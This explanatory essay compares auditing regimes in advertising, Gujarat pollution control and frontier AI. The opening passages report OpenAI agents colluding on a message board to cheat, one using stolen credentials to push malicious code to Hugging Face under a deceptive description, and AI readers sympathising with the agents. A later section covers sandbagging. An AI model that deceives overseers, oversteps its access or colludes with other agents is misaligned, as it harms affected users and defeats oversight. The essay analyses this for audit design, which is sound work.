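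METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The evidence included some 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. As TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) puts it, "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company". Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

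METR found many faults in its AI readers. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader reviewed the case for METR and suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have noticed such a lie.

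Even if METR had spent $400,000 of its own money on the credits, an OpenAI model would still have been reading the evidence about OpenAI's agents. A competitor's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system process its confidential records. METR could perhaps have run a model with downloadable weights on computers inside OpenAI, though the analysis would have been somewhat worse. A cheaper precaution would be to have people read a random sample of the records from start to finish and compare their notes with the model's.

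The gifts may matter more over the long run. The security company GajShield reports in *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about $600,000* that thieves used a stolen METR access key for about three weeks. METR did not have to pay for the roughly $600,000 of usage, because a model developer had provided the credits for free. An organization that depends on gifts of this size would have to replace them if it offended the donor.

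OpenAI also influenced what METR could investigate and publish. It set the dates the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation of the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says it has marked any redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

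The most revealing passage is a footnote in which METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR says these concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although it stands by the conclusions. Few auditors in any industry admit this in print. Because of the footnote, readers know that these concerns may have softened the report, but they can't tell which sentences would have been harsher.

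METR's report was unflattering to OpenAI. It described more than a thousand of the company's agents conspiring to cheat, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI bought a favorable report. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. At first it gave them about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records found with a simple search for use of the message board. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

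The inquiry was still useful to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the work with METR and Redwood Research informed OpenAI's own analysis. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims, though a reader who sees METR's name in it could easily assume otherwise.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors get paid differently comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential must have an auditor visit three times a year to measure their emissions and wastewater. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

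Plants that reported a payment paid their auditors an average of about 24,000 rupees, when $1 was worth about 50 rupees. Duflo and colleagues, who studied mostly textile plants, estimated that a proper audit of one cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements for what they were paid. DoubleVerify's falling fee is less alarming because software can check an extra ad for almost nothing, whereas an extra factory visit takes people, equipment and a laboratory.

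For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator tested a different system on 473 plants, randomly assigning about half to it and leaving the rest under the old rules. Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

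To see how auditors behaved under the old rules, the researchers also had the engineering colleges repeat readings at some of the plants still under those rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%.

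Auditing firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them. The improvement was therefore due at least partly to the change in incentives, and not just to more honest firms joining the new system.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

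The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with a central fund and some repeat readings. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, a randomly chosen auditor would still cut corners. Pollution readings under the new system jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits in 2015 and now requires random assignment.

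The results should not be applied to AI too directly. Auditing in Gujarat was so corrupt that almost any serious reform would have improved it, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results. Random assignment also needs plenty of auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas frontier AI has few qualified evaluators and only a handful of clients. The biggest difference is that an engineering college could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again with the same equipment. Nobody can yet run a comparable check on a claim that a model will not deceive its developer, though it is feasible for narrower claims, such as whether a developer ran a particular test on the version it released.

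Ad verification has one part of the Gujarat package, a fee that does not depend on the result, but it lacks the repeat readings and the pay for accuracy. An advertiser could add both by hiring people to label a random sample of pages and holding back part of the verifier's fee if too many of their labels disagreed with the verifier's. For the shoe company, which pays $7,000 a year, the labeling might cost as much as the verification. But DoubleVerify's hundred largest customers paid it an average of $4.5 million each in 2025. A customer paying that much could check 45,000 pages a year by spending another 1% on reviewers at $1 a page.

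### Other ways to pay AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues list several funding sources that could replace payment by the auditee, including insurers, businesses that use the models, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry levy. They find the evidence too thin to recommend any of them yet, but think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention.

If business users paid for AI audits, the market would be more like ad verification and would have some of the same problems. A hospital that has already bought an AI system may not welcome a report that the purchase was a mistake. Each hospital would also prefer that another one pay, since the same audit would serve them all. The developer could still refuse to give the auditor access.

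Insurers have a better reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive works well for ordinary losses, such as faulty code that shuts down a client's website, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and the developer's policy pays out at most $100 million. An audit that halved the risk would save society an expected $5 million a year but save the insurer only $50,000, so an insurer that considered only its own losses would pay no more than that for the audit. Insurers also have little data on past AI accidents to help them set prices, and some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

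Public money would make auditors independent of the developers, though not of the government. A government that wants its national AI industry to succeed, or that uses the same models in its army, may not want to hear bad news about them. Cost should not be the obstacle, since the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and the computing for METR's inquiry would have cost less than 1% of that. But budgets have to cover such work explicitly. The European Union appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, and TNW points out that this does not settle who pays for the computing an investigation needs.

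A levy is the closest equivalent to the central fund in Gujarat. Anthropic's policy framework, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), similarly calls for government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. A 0.1% levy on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year. That would be enough to cover the computing costs of 25 inquiries like METR's, but much of the money would go to salaries.

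The Gujarat study's argument about choosing auditors also applies here. If the fund pays but the developer still chooses the auditor, as developers would under the audit bill Illinois passed in 2026, the auditor has to please the developer to get the next job. If the developers' own association ran the fund, it could favor auditors who were lenient with all its members. So an outside body should run the fund, choose the auditors and have someone repeat part of their work. With so few qualified auditors, it could not choose truly at random at first, but it could keep a short list for each type of audit and draw from that.

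## What the checked company lets the checker see

Even an auditor that the developer neither chose nor paid would depend on the developer for most of what it saw. Ad verifiers have worked under this limit for years on closed platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok, where the company that sells the ads also controls the pages, the video player and the viewing records.

Verifiers run scripts on ordinary websites, but closed platforms restrict those scripts. Instead, the platform measures the ad with its own software and passes the data to the verifier, which processes it and issues a report in its own name.

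### Checking an ad on YouTube

Eighteen months after the YouTube boycott, Google announced in *New MRC accreditations and partners for Google and YouTube ads measurement* (Pahlavan, 2018) that the MRC was auditing the feed that carries YouTube's viewability data to outside firms. Google wanted accreditation for its links to DoubleVerify and IAS "so advertisers can be confident that YouTube metrics have been third-party verified". The MRC, however, does not consider this "direct independent measurement", according to Pinelli's *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, which Adalytics published. In its accreditation letters, the MRC calls it independent calculation and reporting. An advertiser who sees DoubleVerify's name on a YouTube report could easily miss the difference.

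Suppose the shoe company buys a million impressions through YouTube, and Google gives IAS a list of the videos and the number of ads that ran on each. IAS can open the videos, which are mostly public, and judge their content for itself. It can also spot contradictions, such as a video with more viewable impressions than total impressions. But if Google left a video off the list, counted an ad twice or mistook a bot for a person, IAS would probably never know. The council's audits partly make up for this, because they cover how Google measures and transmits the data as well as how IAS handles them.

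The accreditations are narrow. In a status table dated July 9, the Media Rating Council (2026) lists two outside firms with accredited brand safety services on YouTube. IAS is accredited for videos in English and Spanish, but not for ads watched on connected televisions. Zefr, a smaller verifier, is accredited for televisions too, but only in English, and its accreditation excludes "volumetric data", which presumably means impression counts. The council therefore vouches for Zefr's judgment of a video but not for the number of ads that ran on it, and calculating a violation rate requires both.

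The same table shows that the council has audited the "pipeline", the route by which data reach outside firms, for several kinds of ad on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. For TikTok, it lists only DoubleVerify's measurement of video ads in the mobile app. An advertiser that runs one campaign on all three platforms may get a single report whose figures have had quite different amounts of outside checking.

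Google's own brand safety controls on YouTube are also accredited, and the gaps in this accreditation are the easiest to miss. Google also places YouTube advertisers' videos on partner sites and apps that it does not own. Pinelli confirmed that the accreditation did not cover these partners "in any way". The accreditation also excluded live streams, YouTube Kids and the masthead, the large ad at the top of the home page. The council had not stated that partner sites were excluded because it thought the word "YouTube" implied it, and Pinelli conceded that the council needed to be more explicit. Some verifiers had begun to receive data from the partner sites. The council expected them to report these figures separately and label them unaccredited, but was still trying to confirm that they did. The 2026 table does carry a note that the accreditation excludes live streams and embedded videos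 (YouTube videos that play on other websites).

An exclusion like this can make the reported violation rate much lower than the rate for the whole campaign, even if every number in the report is correct. Suppose that 900,000 of the shoe company's million impressions ran on YouTube and 100,000 on partner sites. The report covers only YouTube and flags 900 impressions, a violation rate of 0.1%. If 5% of the partner impressions were unsuitable, that would add 5,000 violations and raise the rate for the whole campaign to 0.59%, nearly six times the reported rate.

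The shoe company could demand a separate line for partner sites, or avoid those sites. Someone could test Google's list by paying volunteers to record the ads they see on YouTube and then looking for each ad in Google's data. If 1,000 recorded ads all turned up, the share of ads missing from the data would be at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, assuming the volunteers' viewing was typical. But Google would have to supply records detailed enough to match individual ads, and it could refuse on privacy grounds.

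### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT, but outside checking of those ads has barely started. According to Digiday's *OpenAI ads boss David Dugan on third-party measurement*, advertisers get data on bids and outcomes but no proof that an ad reached a real person. Dugan called outside measurement "a natural step" but named no partners and gave no date.

OpenAI does not share the contents of chats with advertisers. Claire Holubowskyj of the research firm Enders Analysis told Digiday that this makes outside verification a requirement if OpenAI wants advertisers' trust. The policy also makes verification harder, because the content beside a ChatGPT ad is a private conversation, and letting a verifier read it would create a serious privacy problem. On YouTube, a verifier has to accept Google's counts but can at least watch the video.

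OpenAI could run a verifier's classifier on its own computers and release only the labels. The verifier would then need a way to test those labels without reading anyone's chats. Its staff could hold their own conversations, for example about a bereavement or a terrorist attack, and note which ads appeared. This would catch an obvious failure, such as an ad for funeral insurance beside a message about suicide, but it would not produce a violation rate, because nobody outside OpenAI would know how closely the staff's conversations resembled those of real users.

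### From a model's answers to a company's records

An AI evaluator that can only send a model requests and read its answers is in much the same position as the staff with their test chats. This access is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, since one working cyberattack proves it. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the model can't, because the evaluator may have asked badly, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

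A developer can reduce these doubts without exposing the model's internals. It can switch off the filter for the evaluator, provide several versions to compare, or reveal the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Partial access to the internals, known as "gray-box" access, lets an evaluator investigate sandbagging more directly. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and use it to check that customers are getting the same one. Without that check, a developer could pass an audit with a cautious model and sell a different one, perhaps only because an engineer changed a setting.

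Full, or "white-box", access includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers can then study how the model produces its answers, or retrain a copy to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Current methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, so even full access can't prove that a model is safe. Full access to one model also reveals nothing about another that the company uses only in-house.

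Auditors need company records to find what they haven't been told. Logs of computing use might reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned, and release checklists might show that a virology test was run on an older version of the model. But the company writes these records, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that documents describe how safeguards should work, which may not be how they work in practice. Interviews help because an engineer may casually mention that everyone skips a step that the checklist marks as done.

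The most convincing check is to repeat the developer's own test, but the Forum doubts this will often be possible. The assessor needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and some of these may reveal company secrets. The Forum represents the developers, who would rather not share them. It recommends focusing on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold, which is a sensible way to use limited access.

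### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues base their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on access, time and methods. The last column gives their view in January 2026 of when each level would be feasible. The dates for the top two assume large investments starting soon.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can still miss | When feasible |
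|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of one system, with some internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between paperwork and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results, ignored policies | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
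| AAL-3, high | Years | Full internals of all models; any process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Active attempts to deceive the auditor | Very little, if the methods work | Perhaps late 2027 |

In January, AAL-1 was the highest level that audits reached in practice. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They concede that an AAL-1 check would not count as an audit in some other industries. At AAL-4, auditors would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering and pay bounties to whistleblowers who reported hidden computing power. These methods resemble arms control more than accounting, and Brundage and colleagues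 call the result "treaty-grade".

The levels are useful mainly because they limit what an auditor can claim. In the paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditor spent three weeks testing a system through its ordinary interface and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. In the sample for AAL-2, the auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rule. A company could reduce either conclusion to "passed an independent audit" in a press release.

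By these standards, a verifier's work on YouTube resembles AAL-1, since it accepts Google's figures largely unchecked. But the levels measure how confident the auditor can be, and the public may be much less able to judge. An auditor could have unrestricted access to the company for years and then publish one sentence. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 came closer to this problem than any earlier work had.

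### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Developers still largely decide which evaluators get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let a leading British AI safety institute test its latest model. A month later, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. It may have had good reasons for both decisions, but a developer that can refuse one evaluator and admit another has a lot of influence over what the public learns.

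METR had already shown that it would use its access to disagree. In May it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its models were used, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

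METR's next job was larger and ran from August 12 to October 29. Its staff, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but, as in its inquiry at OpenAI, accepted free use of the company's models. In length and access, this looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1, although METR investigated one question rather than auditing the whole company.

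METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One input was an index of capabilities on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

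METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. The press reported this version, for instance in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

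Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold. Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence was defensible, but it left out a doubt that readers needed. In its published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it said that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves, because they had only the public version.

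### What the redactions cost readers

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's work. METR reports at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By comparison, the MRC explained the gap in Google's accreditation only after someone asked.

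Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a stronger argument than the usual one about trade secrets. If the missing pages explain how a company doubled the speed of its research, publishing them could help every competitor do the same, which anyone worried by METR's findings should not want. But a company that cared only about its lead over competitors would redact the same pages and could give the same reason. Readers can't tell which motive is behind the redactions, and METR says some of them are hard even to describe without revealing what they hide.

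The secrecy probably also covers the evidence that readers most need. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. To estimate how much of a speed-up comes from AI, an evaluator has to separate AI's effect from that of more computers and staff. Without those figures, nobody else can check the 80%.

METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) drew this distinction six weeks before the assessment appeared. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie. But she argues that they should not have to trust evaluators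 on difficult scientific questions, because then nobody could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came closer to this standard. In it, METR could state that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Even so, the public version of the November assessment contained substantial information. The day after it came out, Cotra (2026), who had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had only said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently.

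A more skeptical reader, however, cannot determine how much progress has sped up. The public benchmark analysis is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling, and the evidence that might narrow this range is missing. METR also reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as one of the central findings but regrets that Anthropic redacted material on it. Readers also cannot assume that a company would want to hide rapid progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would welcome news that its research had doubled in speed.

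On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. He conceded that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not rule out showing it privately to a committee that has to judge the risks.

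Byrne has the stronger argument. The danger of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from everyone outside METR and Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that the public get a redacted report while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and members of Parliament would need technical advisers to understand much of the evidence. A second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms might be more useful, since it could assess the ambiguous evidence independently and publish whether it reached the same estimate.

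Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted evidence after a delay. If AI research really is moving twice as fast as before, secrets should lose their value to competitors sooner, and a method that would help a rival in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. Publication would come too late to guide decisions about the current models, but it would let outsiders check METR's judgment, and evaluators and developers would both know in advance that outsiders were going to check it.

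## Voluntary accreditation of ad verifiers and AI auditors

Few people who rely on a verifier or auditor see its evidence, but they can ask whether someone competent has evaluated it. In American advertising, the Media Rating Council (MRC) has done such evaluations since the 1960s. No law requires verifiers to take part, and they can sell their reports without the council's approval.

### Origins in Congress

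In 1960 Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas opened an investigation into the accuracy of broadcast ratings. His public hearings ran from March 1963 to September 1964, according to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*. The industry set up the Broadcast Rating Council, now the Media Rating Council (MRC), and its first standards took effect in March 1964, while the hearings were still going on. Harris's final report, released in January 1966, advised against regulation "at this time" because a law would burden the government and probably achieve no more than the industry could by itself.

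The threat of a law returned after Nielsen began replacing its local television measurements with a new meter in 2004, which drew complaints to Congress. At a U.S. Senate hearing, the sponsor of a bill on ratings said he "didn't see that voluntary industry efforts were making any headway". The council had drafted a code of conduct, but Nielsen would not sign it without major changes. The code the council adopted in 2008 asks a company replacing a widely used ratings product to have the new one audited before launch, but lets the company sell it without accreditation.

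### Members, money and votes

The council's members are organizations that use audience figures, such as broadcasters, publishers, advertising agencies and advertisers. Companies that produce the figures, such as Nielsen, cannot join. In *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009), the council's chief executive told Congress that membership dues, the council's only income, were $12,500 a year, or half that for small organizations, and that the board had about 115 seats, one for each membership.

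The audited company pays for its own audit, but the council hires the accounting firm that does the work. This resembles the central fund in Gujarat and makes it harder for a verifier to shop for a lenient auditor. The pool of firms is small, though. In 2009 the council used Ernst & Young, Deloitte and PricewaterhouseCoopers, and it copied Ernst & Young staff on its 2026 accreditation letters to both DoubleVerify and IAS.

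The members vote on who gets accredited, and a group with several subsidiaries can hold several votes. The *Select Committee Report* (2005) lists five votes each for NBC's owner, CBS's owner and Univision in 2004, four for ABC and two for Fox's owner. Together they held 21 of the 92 votes, while all the advertising agencies combined held 8.

Those figures are old, but such an imbalance would matter for ad verification. When a verifier mistakes a bot for a human, the media company selling the ad gets paid and the advertiser bears the cost. Sellers therefore have little reason to want strict bot detection but good reason to complain about wrongly blocked pages. The council bars members from voting on matters in which they have a vested interest, which can exclude a verifier's business partner but hardly every company that sells ads.

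### From application to renewal

A new verifier seeking accreditation for its bot detection can start with a pre-audit, which looks for problems before the full audit. It then answers a long questionnaire and hands over its procedure manuals, and the accountants test whether it does what it has described. Their report can run to 400 pages. A committee of interested members reads the draft, questions the accountants, hears a recommendation from the council's staff and votes. The chief executive sends the result and his own view to the board, which makes the final decision. If he disagrees with the committee, he must call a board meeting.

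The accreditation process can take years. Cuende, which measures outdoor advertising, finished its pre-audit in August 2021, and the council reviewed Cuende's first full audit in March 2024. Cuende withdrew in June 2026 without gaining accreditation.

A verifier accredited by the Media Rating Council gets a letter and the right to display the council's logo, and must go through an audit every year to keep them. The council renewed some parts of DoubleVerify's accreditation in November 2024 but others only in June 2025, "following remediation efforts" (Media Rating Council, 2025). It did not identify in its public letter what DoubleVerify had to fix.

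Customers generally can't find out, because the audit reports are confidential. The Media Rating Council publishes its standards and decisions, but it needs the consent of both the verifier and the accountants to discuss what an audit found. Members can read the reports under a confidentiality agreement, and the council's *Benefits of Membership* lists this as a reason to join. The shoe company pays its verifier $7,000, and at the 2009 membership price it would have to pay almost twice that to read the audit of its verifier.

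### What DoubleVerify's letter covers

The letter that the Media Rating Council sent DoubleVerify on April 13, 2026 shows how finely the council divides its approval.

| What the letter accredits | Limits |
|---|---|
| Counts of ads on websites, in apps and on connected televisions | None on bots: the counts exclude disguised ones as well as declared ones |
| Viewable video ads on connected televisions | Only apps that have passed a certification process |
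| Labels for pages, sites and apps | Depth varies by language |
| Filters used before purchase | In one bundled product, the fraud filter covers only fraudulent sites and apps |
| Reports on Facebook and Instagram | Main feeds only; no accredited removal of disguised bots |
| Reports on YouTube | Some kinds of video ad only; no accredited removal of disguised bots |
| Reports on TikTok | Video ads in the mobile app only |
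| Scores for how much attention an ad got | Websites and apps, but not televisions |

DoubleVerify's accreditation letter lists more than 170 languages, including Latin and the invented language Volapük. For most of them, it accredits only "binary classification", presumably a single yes-or-no judgment. It covers labels for individual pages in about 40 languages and labels for connected television in ten. DoubleVerify could truthfully tell a client that it has accreditation in Zulu, and the client might then assume far more protection than it gets.

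Accreditation means that DoubleVerify's statistics comply with the published standards and with the procedures it described to the council. Compliance matters because a verifier that skipped its own procedures would be useless. But the accreditation letter contains no error rate, and a verifier could follow an approved method and still mislabel many pages.

The council can accredit an error rate when a company produces one. Its accreditation of YouTube's brand safety controls covers the share of ads that run on unsafe videos. Google randomly samples 1,000 impressions a day, five days a week, has people review the videos, and averages the results over 60,000 impressions. It reports a rate below 1%, with a margin of error of 5% to 10% of the measured rate. A simple random sample of 60,000 gives a margin that narrow only if the rate is at least about 0.6%, so the true rate is probably closer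 to 1% than to zero. Videos deleted before review drop out of the sample, which could hide some of the worst ones, though Google considers the effect insignificant. Even so, an advertiser learns more from this rate than from a long list of accredited metrics, and verifiers could produce a similar one for the pages they pass.

### Grants, renewals and exits

In the first half of 2026, the Media Rating Council granted 12 accreditations, most of which extended a company's existing accreditation, and issued 10 plain renewals. It revoked no accreditations and rejected no applicants. One grant, for IAS's filters for avoiding bots before purchase (Media Rating Council, 2026), filled a gap that the 2025 dispute over bots had exposed.

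Several companies left, however, and most of the recent losses of accreditation began with a company's own decision.

| When | Service | Council's action | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Meta's brand safety controls | Revoked | Meta withdrew |
| September 2025 | GumGum's brand safety labels for web pages | Revoked | GumGum withdrew |
| September 2025 | Nielsen's radio diaries in seven markets | Revoked | None |
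| January 2026 | IAS's measurement of attention and of ads in video games | Removed from the process | IAS did not intend to have an outside audit |
| June 2026 | Nielsen's remaining accredited radio diaries | Unaccredited for up to six months | Nielsen paused its audits |
| June 2026 | VideoAmp's television ratings and Nielsen One | Removed from the process | Both companies withdrew |

The Media Rating Council (2025) uses the word "revoked" both for Meta, which withdrew, and for the seven Nielsen markets, where the council did not say that Nielsen had withdrawn. Meta had held the accreditation for its main feeds for only a few months. According to EMARKETER's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*, the council granted it in June 2025, and Meta said that its advertisers valued the validation of third-party metrics. Meta's withdrawal also ended the accreditation of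 its published error rate.

The removal of IAS's two products, which the Media Rating Council (2026) announced in April, did not end any accreditation because neither product had ever been accredited. The more important change came in June, when the council renewed IAS's main measurement system "excluding Ad verification". The letter that the Media Rating Council (2026) sent in July does not list the labeling of sites and pages, a service that Integral Ad Science's *Compliance* page had earlier included among its accredited products. Neither document shows whether IAS failed, withdrew or was still waiting for a decision. The exclusion is probably the most important part of the update for an advertiser that hired IAS to keep its ads off racist pages.

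A company that leaves can also get approval elsewhere. *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* (Daily Research News Online, 2026) reports that VideoAmp quit the council's process in June but plans to reconsider in 2027. In September another industry group, the U.S. JIC, recertified VideoAmp's figures as a national "currency", fit for buying and selling television ads (MediaPost, *U.S. JIC Recertifies Comscore, iSpot, VideoAmp For 'Transactability'*, 2026). The two groups ask different questions, so VideoAmp wasn't necessarily looking for an easier test. But a buyer told only that VideoAmp is "certified" would not know that it had left an audit three months earlier.

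### Nielsen's suspension

Nielsen is the best test of whether the council can discipline a company its members depend on. After the council suspended Nielsen's television accreditation in 2021 over the pandemic undercount, networks began looking for other suppliers, according to Next TV's *Media Rating Council Says Comscore Local and National TV Services Being Audited*. Nielsen went ahead with a new product, Nielsen One. Headlines collected on Next TV's *Media Rating Council* page show that as the launch approached, the council kept the suspension in place and still had a list of "material non-compliance situations".

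So the council did act against the dominant firm, and it didn't restore accreditation to the national ratings until 2023. But Nielsen could keep selling its ratings during the suspension because it didn't need accreditation to sell them. The suspension probably worked by confirming the networks' suspicions and giving them an argument to use in negotiations. Rivals were courting Nielsen's customers at the same time, so it's impossible to isolate the suspension's effect.

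The council has remained willing to confront Nielsen. In January 2025 it accredited Nielsen's new national service, which combines a panel of households with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions. It then noticed odd changes in that year's results, including a marked fall in viewing among people aged 25 to 54, and set out what Nielsen had to do to keep its accreditation (TV Technology, *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service*). The service was still accredited in March 2026 (Media Rating Council, *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel*, 2026).

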